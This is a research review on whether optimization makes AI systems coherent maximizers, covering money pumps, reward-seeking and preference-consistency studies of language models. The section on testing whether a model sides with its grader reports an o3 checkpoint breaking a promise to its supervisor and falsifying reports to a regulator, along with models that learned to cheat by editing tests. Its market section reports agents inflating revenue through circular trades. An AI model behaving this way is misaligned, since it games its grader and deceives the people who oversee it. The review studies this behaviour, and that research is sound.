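*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which behaviours the reward evaluates. This limits even a grader that counts money. If the agent goes round the circle 99% of the time and the algorithm compares attempts in groups of eight, only about 8% of the groups will contain a refusal. In the other groups every attempt scores 70, so none is above average and the agent learns nothing from them.

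The repair may also be narrower than the table suggests. The agent could just learn not to take back a printer it has given up, much as Omohundro's driver could adopt a rule against visiting any city twice. To change the preferences themselves, the grader would have to score the choice between each pair separately.

The last row assumes that the agent learns about each situation separately. But a neural network uses the same weights in all of them, so an agent that learns to refuse wasteful subscriptions may also become warier of printer swaps. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a model of training in which skills and motivations spread between tasks according to how similar the tasks are. This spread can be limited, as when KataGo practised against one shape of loop and remained vulnerable to others.

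Whether training rewards consistent choices also depends on the grader. If the grader gives each outcome a single number, the highest-scoring choices will be consistent with one another. But if human raters compare answers in pairs, the majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as can happen when a company board votes. A model that learned to satisfy these preferences perfectly would make circular choices.

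### Yudkowsky's reply to Shah

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped develop the coherence argument, thinks the first row of the table describes almost every realistic case. Shah had pointed out that some utility function fits any behaviour, including running in circles. Yudkowsky replied that in practice, in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes, an agent that pays to trade in circles will score worse than one that doesn't. He thinks the same pressure on biological organisms is why they mostly behave in daily life as if they ranked their desires.

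This answers Shah well where the grader penalises the waste, because inventing a utility function to fit the circling won't raise the agent's score.

Critics in the same discussion replied that Yudkowsky had combined two claims. The first is that developers will keep training AI systems on long tasks and rewarding results, and the second is that systems very good at achieving results will act like consistent maximizers. The first claim is a forecast about developers, and no coherence theorem supports it. The critics accepted that developers already train systems this way, but thought the real dispute was whether such systems will care about almost nothing except outcomes.

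One critic imagined a play stock market in a classroom where the students don't care about the pretend money and only want prices to match numbers they find funny, which would create obvious arbitrage opportunities everywhere. Another participant replied that those students would soon run out of money and leave the market to coherent traders. This happens only if losses carry over. If the teacher hands out new money every lesson and doesn't grade the totals, the prices can stay that way all year. Training attempts often start afresh too, so a loss affects what an AI system learns only if it lowers the system's score.

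Yudkowsky's argument also depends on grading *later* outcomes, and some training scores one answer at a time. The shopping assistant recommends laptop A over B, B over C, and C over A, but if each conversation compares only two laptops, no single attempt contains the full circle. A grader with a consistent measure of laptop quality would still mark down at least one of the three recommendations, while one that checks only whether the customer seemed pleased might approve them all.

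### Habits that belong to particular contexts

A model can also earn high scores without a goal that covers all its behaviour. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained system need not aim for reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an account of this view based on cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions and that particular contexts can activate. In Turner's example, a robot learns to grab trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view. Reward has strengthened the connection between seeing trash and grabbing it, but the robot doesn't need to have a concept of reward or want a clean room.

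Many such habits could coexist and clash, as the two rules for trading rain insurance did. An office agent might learn to buy printers at £90 when restocking supplies and to sell the same printers at £80 when clearing out storage, and earn top marks in both tasks. Training will correct this only if some grader scores the combined result.

Bales suggests that the pressure towards maximization is strongest in the situations an AI encounters often. If so, a model whose weights stay fixed after training should behave most like a maximizer in situations that resemble its training. The habits view implies much the same. On either account, a coding model could be much more consistent about which bugs to fix first than about which job offer a user should take.

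### Why varied training could favour a single strategy

The number of kinds of task in training may determine how much a model relies on narrow habits. Suppose a model can handle each kind of task with either a habit that works only there or a general strategy that works on all of them, such as working out what the grader wants and doing it. Both earn the same reward, but the general strategy starts a thousand times weaker than each habit. Each round of training uses one kind of task and makes both the habit for that task and the general strategy 1% stronger. The model trains for 1,000 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task, and then uses the strategies in proportion to their strength.

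| Kinds of task | Rounds that strengthen each habit | How often the model uses the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 500 | 13% |
| 4 | 250 | 64% |
| 10 | 100 | 89% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |

The amount of training is the same in every row. As variety increases, each habit gets less of that training, but every round still strengthens the general strategy.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework, the Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can use it to test arguments that have mostly been verbal. The team checked it on a range of models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking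 reward.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, leads to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In the simplified sum above, the general strategy can gain at most 1,000 rounds of growth on the habits, however many kinds of task there are.

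The sum also assumes that habits never transfer. If skill at fixing Python programs helps with programs in other languages, as Puria's account would suggest, a hundred programming tasks may count as only a few kinds. The sum also includes no penalty for working out what the grader rewards, which takes time and sometimes leads to wrong guesses.

Developers also use several kinds of training on the same model. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that a model is more likely to learn circuits that are simple and useful in every kind of training it goes through. For example, reinforcement learning on long tasks may encourage a model to seek power, while training on examples of good behaviour may remove that tendency but leave its general abilities intact.

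This reasoning applies to doing what the user intended as well as to reward-seeking, since both are strategies that work everywhere. The two earn the same score whenever the grader rewards what the user intended, so their scores can differ only when it rewards something else.

### Testing whether a model sides with its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer loops. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model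 is following the grader's preference over the users'.

The documents had to mention both the grader and users, because a model given information only about the grader might infer that users liked comprehensions too. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no such descriptions to imitate.

To check the method, the team trained versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

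The team then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single run of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three choices of coding style, six pairings of authorities and two directions of conflict. The fourth authority was EU law, which they expected to have little influence on a model writing code.

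On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had probably not just become more responsive to documents in general.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader who wants finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped what the two wanted. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

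| | Grader wants finished tasks | Grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator. In one attempt where the late checkpoint broke its promise, its reasoning included both that the leadership would count a broken commitment as a failure and that the grader would be running tests on the code.

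Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards whichever the grader preferred, comprehensions or loops, was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain the increase.

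The evidence about o3 comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. The null result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results. It could mean that the method needed more adjustment for Olmo 3, or that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking only in some models or under some training conditions.

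### Whether seeking reward everywhere would be one goal

A model that sought reward in every situation would have a single goal across all contexts, which is one thing the coherence argument predicts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of such systems, which aim at whatever gets them selected in training or deployment, with reward as one example. Training might favour a single goal because a pattern that applies widely is reinforced in more situations.

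In the calculation above, the general strategy spreads because every round of training strengthens it. The habits it displaces need not contradict one another or cause any loss, so this route to a single goal does not involve money pumps. Even if training does produce systems with one overriding goal, that would not show that exploitation or waste had forced them to become coherent.

A reward-seeker could also look very inconsistent to its owner. If one grader rewards the office agent for keeping the stockroom full and another rewards it for clearing space, an agent that seeks only reward will buy printers at £90 and sell them at £80. The company loses £10 each time, but the agent is rewarded for both trades. Removing the conflict would require changing the grading, since the agent has no reason to fix it.

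It is less clear whether a reward-seeker's goal would amount to a utility function. Bronson Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, says that there isn't always a single grader behind a model's reasoning, though in many environments models do reason about a literal grader and search for it. Pleasing whichever grader is present is a rule for each task, and it doesn't determine how much approval in one task is worth relative to approval in another. When training scores every attempt separately, the model never has to make that comparison. The rule also gives no guidance when there is no grader, and Højmark and colleagues expect a reward-seeker to be especially unreliable then.

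A bundle of habits could produce much of the same behaviour as reward-seeking, but it should respond differently to new information about graders. A reward-seeker will change what it does as soon as it learns that a grader's preferences have changed, while a robot that grabs trash out of habit will keep grabbing until more training weakens the habit. The o3 results favour reward-seeking on this point, because the documents described preferences without rewarding the model for following them. But the model may just have a broad habit of pleasing graders when it writes code. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to a range of situations, and allow that a model might think about graders in programming tasks but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. Repeating the experiment with tasks unlike programming, such as negotiation or medical advice, would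 show how general the tendency is.

A stricter test would offer the model trades between scores on different tasks. Suppose it would trade 5 points on coding for 10 on translation, then the 10 translation points for 10 on negotiation, and then the 10 negotiation points for 4 on coding. Each round would leave it one coding point worse off, even though it was supposed to be maximizing its scores. Højmark and colleagues tested only whose preferences a model follows within one task, so their results don't show whether a model that seeks reward would refuse this money pump.

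## Whether more capable AI systems are measurably more coherent

Researchers have asked language models to choose between hundreds of things, from kayaks to reductions in global poverty, and checked whether their choices were consistent. More capable models have generally been through more optimization, so their choices should be more consistent if optimization makes AI systems coherent.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

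In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and had them choose one by answering only A or B. A model might have to choose between receiving a kayak and seeing global poverty fall by 10%. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then calculated how often the model chose each outcome.

They next looked for a utility function that would explain these figures. Models sometimes change their answers, so each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*) around it. The predicted chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

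P(*x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)])

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse has 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the kayak Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. A program fits the averages and variances to most of the answers, and the researchers check how well the fitted values predict the rest. Circular preferences fit badly because no three averages can satisfy A > B > C > A.

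The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Cycles also became rarer. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Easy questions probably account for part of this. One outcome on the list is a devastating asteroid impact, and a model that ranks the impact below everything else can't produce a cycle that includes it.

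The team could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, with greater accuracy for larger models. This suggests, but doesn't show, that the models contain explicit utility functions. A model's activity holds much information about the text it has read, and the model may not use all of that information when it chooses.

### Gambles

An expected-utility maximizer should value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, so a coin toss between outcomes with utilities of 1 and −1 should have a utility of 0. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of gambles directly from models' choices and compared it with this average. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models. The same was true when models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with an election. In those cases, the correlation between the gap and the exam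 score was −0.68.

This is related to independence, but a gap would not prove that the axiom is violated. The fitted utilities depend on how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's depend on which gambles an agent accepts, so an agent could satisfy all four axioms and still have two different utility scales.

Allais's gambles test independence more directly, though the result can be ambiguous. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's argument that someone who can't compare all the options could make Allais's choices without violating independence. A model that makes those choices may therefore have incomplete preferences, which are harder to exploit than inconsistent ones.

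### Choosing whichever option comes first

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think models pick by position when they are indifferent but have to answer. They therefore average over the two orders, so a model that always picks the first option is counted as evenly split. The fitted utilities predict other choices better after this averaging. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they also stayed much the same when the team translated the questions, reworded them, added typos or changed the option labels.

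Indifference is a reasonable explanation for picking whichever option is listed first at a single price, but not over a range of prices. Suppose GPT-4o picked the first option at every price from $2,500 to $3,500. A trader could list the car first and sell it to the model for $3,500, then list the money first and buy the car back for $2,500, so the model would lose $1,000. An agent that prefers more money to less can't be indifferent between the car and both sums without violating transitivity.

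Averaging can also create an order that was never in the answers. The table shows an invented model's choices among A, B and C.

| | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the original order, this model usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the reversed order, it usually has the opposite preference for each pair. Yet the averages rank A first, B second and C third.

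*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2. The models had to say which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated a different one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. Each model judged six sets of acts, each in both orders. Across all models and orders, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles in 60% of sets. Random choices would do so only about once in 400 sets. But reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

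When Wasson and colleagues averaged all their results, four of the five models had consistent and nearly identical rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of those from the separate sets. The researchers read each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word, before it could reason, so models that think before answering may do better.

Order effects don't explain every cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models and found significant inconsistency even when they kept the wording and order fixed. In one task, models chose whom a runaway car should hit. gpt-oss-20b chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

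They suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions, so its overall choices can be circular, as a company board's votes can be. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single one. Wasson and colleagues tested the same idea on their moral questions and found that a mixture fitted only 22% of their sets. The number of rankings also varied a lot between tasks. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car, but its judgments of which jokes were funnier required about three.

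### Making an option better

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) challenges the link between capability and coherence. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers an outcome to a new apartment, for example, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the apartment. A set of seven versions passes the test if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

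On average, 59.5% of the series passed. The table shows the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| Mini | 54% | 74% |
| Standard (largest) | 41% | 59% |

All three models did better with time to reason, but the largest did worse than the middle one. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60%. When Ajayi and colleagues showed models two versions of the same outcome, the models nearly always picked the better one, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding which was better.

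The pass mark is too strict because a drop from 50% to 48% anywhere in the series counts as a failure. It is also too lenient because a model that rejects all seven versions passes, since its choices never move in the wrong direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, and its average choices changed very little from the worst version to the best.

The same problem affects the comparison that bears most directly on training. The basic version of GLM-4.5, before any training as an assistant, passed only 10% of the time, while the finished model passed 79.5% of the time without reasoning. Much of this difference may come from the scoring rather than the further training. Ajayi and colleagues scored the basic version from its exact probabilities, which can reveal tiny dips that twenty A-or-B answers would hide, and a curve with no reversals fitted the two models' choices almost equally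 well.

### Preferences that models act on

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose, so the choice had consequences for the model, unlike a choice between kayaks and horses. In one experiment, where the tasks were questions like those on Quora, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67).

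Part of this came from weaker models that tended to pick whichever task was in a particular position. Excluding the models with a strong position bias left 14, and the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could easily be chance. In another experiment, with tasks from 44 occupations, the correlation without the biased models was only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, since a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. That is fair when asking whether someone could exploit the model, but less so when asking whether the model's values are becoming better organized.

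A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and these functions predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports, and to translate texts. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome highly in some prompts and low in others.

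Judges who couldn't see the promises preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which chance could explain. When the prompt simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the result 77% of the time, so the models could have done better work. These models' utility functions therefore didn't predict their effort, though they might still have predicted direct choices. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering freely, for example about which painting to save from a fire.

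### Prices and circular trades

A money pump needs an agent that will act on its inconsistent prices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' prices are consistent. They asked models how much a person would pay for various items and to exchange one item for another. Suppose a shopping agent answers $50 for a lamp, $30 for a clock and $35 to swap the clock for the lamp. With a single utility function, the swap should be worth $20. If the agent will trade at all these prices, a dealer can sell it the clock for $30, swap the clock for the lamp for $35, and buy the lamp back for $50. The dealer then has both items again and has made $15.

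Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' answers. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the inconsistency is in those estimates and not necessarily in the models' own preferences. A person whose money the agent spends would lose the same amount in either case.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found models to be much more consistent when choosing between financial portfolios. In their economic content, the models' choices fitted the textbook account of a rational agent. But the same models often valued identical portfolios differently when the researchers changed the label or the position. A trader could exploit that weakness by controlling how an agent sees its options, but not by changing prices alone.

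However, a circle of real trades does not prove that an agent is incoherent. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, two GPT-6 Astra agents with a revenue target sold each other 30 kg of coffee at about 60 times the market price. Each ended up with as much coffee as before and $30,000 of extra revenue on its books. This is a consistent way to pursue recorded revenue.

### The hot mess theory

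Other researchers expect coherence to decline as intelligence grows. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, pointed out that people are the smartest creatures we know of but constantly undermine their own goals. To test the idea, he asked colleagues with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning to rank 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organizations and AI models. Five ranked them by intelligence and six others by coherence. He described coherence partly as how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour.

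Within each category, the entities that one group rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent by the other group. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that they may have had more trouble understanding what intelligent creatures were doing. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but have plans that are harder to make out. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that his question combined at least two different ideas of coherence.

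Sohl-Dickstein later helped test the theory directly on AI systems. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models attempt the same problem many times and split the models' error into bias² and variance, as Gigerenzer and Brighton did for fitted curves. Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error. In the table, the right answer is 100, and each invented model gives its two answers equally often.

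| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 70 and 90 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Large model | 92 and 104 | 4 | 36 | 40 | 90% |
| Broken model | always 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |

Under this definition, the large model is far more "incoherent" than the small one, even though it has less bias and less variance, because its bias has fallen faster than its variance. The broken model counts as perfectly coherent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to the definition for this reason and notes that a rock would also count as extremely coherent.

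The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Harder problems take longer, so the team also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but more of their error was random.

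Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

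Averaging *n* attempts divides the variance, which is the random part of the error, by *n* and leaves the bias unchanged. Nine attempts would cut the large model's variance from 36 to 4 and its incoherence from 90% to 50%. An agent can't use averaging to correct actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or selling a house.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures by advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes beyond their evidence, because their tasks had known right answers and goals they considered well specified. They also worry that if developers train a system towards the wrong goal, that systematic error will dominate as other errors shrink. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub argues that how much a system influences its surroundings matters more than how coherent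 it is.

Newer agents' results still vary a good deal. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when agents repeated the same 50 tasks, the share of tasks on which results changed between runs ranged from 18% for a GPT model to 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. In a larger set of 87 tasks, the Sonnet model's results changed on only 25%. It succeeded at least once in five attempts on 24 of those tasks, but every time on only 12.

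### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different things as incoherence. Three simple agents show how much the choice of test can matter.

| | Cycles, averaging over both orders | Cycles, showing each pair once in random order | Random share of errors on an identical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | Always | Always | None |
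| Has one clear ranking but sometimes slips | Few | Some | Large |
| Always picks the first option | None, since every pair ties | A quarter of all triples | None |

The first agent is the victim in the money-pump argument, but it would count as coherent under the test in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The same test would class the second as incoherent, even though it has the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues looked for. A capable model could therefore come to rank outcomes more clearly while a growing share of its remaining mistakes was random.

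Even tests of transitivity set different standards. Suppose a model always chooses B over C, chooses A over B 60% of the time, and chooses A over C 75% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, since A usually beats both B and C. Mazeika and colleagues' formula can fit them by giving A a large variance. But Chawla and colleagues would count them as inconsistent, because they expect A to beat C at least as reliably as B does.

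Models have also changed a great deal since the 2025 study, which included many small models that could barely follow the question. Including such models makes a trend easier to find. The GPT-5.4 models in the study by Ajayi and colleagues are all fairly capable. Developers also often train small models to imitate large ones, so a model's size may no longer be a good guide to how it learned its preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of this kind depend on the prompt, the model version and the subject, and advises against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function.

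### What would show that selection was the cause

If more capable models are more coherent, competition or exploitation need not be the reason. A more capable model's choices depend more on the content of the two options and less on their order, which removes preference cycles even if nobody penalizes them. It has also learned more from human writing, where people agree that a fall in poverty is better than an asteroid impact. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training text explains why larger models' utilities resemble one another, and it could also explain much of each model's consistency.

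Some of the preferences are hard to explain by commercial pressure. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more averse to tedious work such as alphabetizing words, which many customers want AI to do. The researchers had no access to versions of the models from before they were trained as assistants, so they couldn't tell at what stage any of these preferences arose.

An experiment could separate the explanations by training three groups of copies of the same model. The first group would trade goods while rival programs searched for money pumps, and every loss would lower its score. The second would face the same offers and lose as many points on average, but at random, so that inconsistent choices carried no extra penalty. The third would train on something unrelated, such as mathematics, until its general ability matched that of the others. Each group would need many copies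 because a single training run can give an unusual result.

The researchers would then test all three groups on choices that no rival had exploited and that no longer affected any score. These could include Allais's gambles, choices between tasks, and shopping on a budget. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains how to score a shopping test of the kind List and Millimet gave to young people. Suppose a model spends £10 on basket A when basket B would cost £8, and later spends £10 on B when A would cost £9. These choices conflict, but the conflict disappears if we ignore any alternative that costs 90% of the budget or more. The model therefore scores 0.9, while a consistent shopper would score 1.

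If exploitation makes agents coherent in general, the first group should do best on all these tests. If it does better only on trades like those in its training, it has learned to handle only that kind of trade, as people in the preference-reversal experiments may have done. If all three groups improve equally, general ability is the more likely cause.

Testing the effect of competition between finished systems requires a different experiment, with the same kind of control group as the simulated arithmetic market. Researchers could fill a market with agents whose weights and instructions stay fixed, remove those that go bankrupt, and compare the remaining agents with those left after random removals. The agents that avoided bankruptcy should be more coherent than the control group only if inconsistency helped bankrupt the others.
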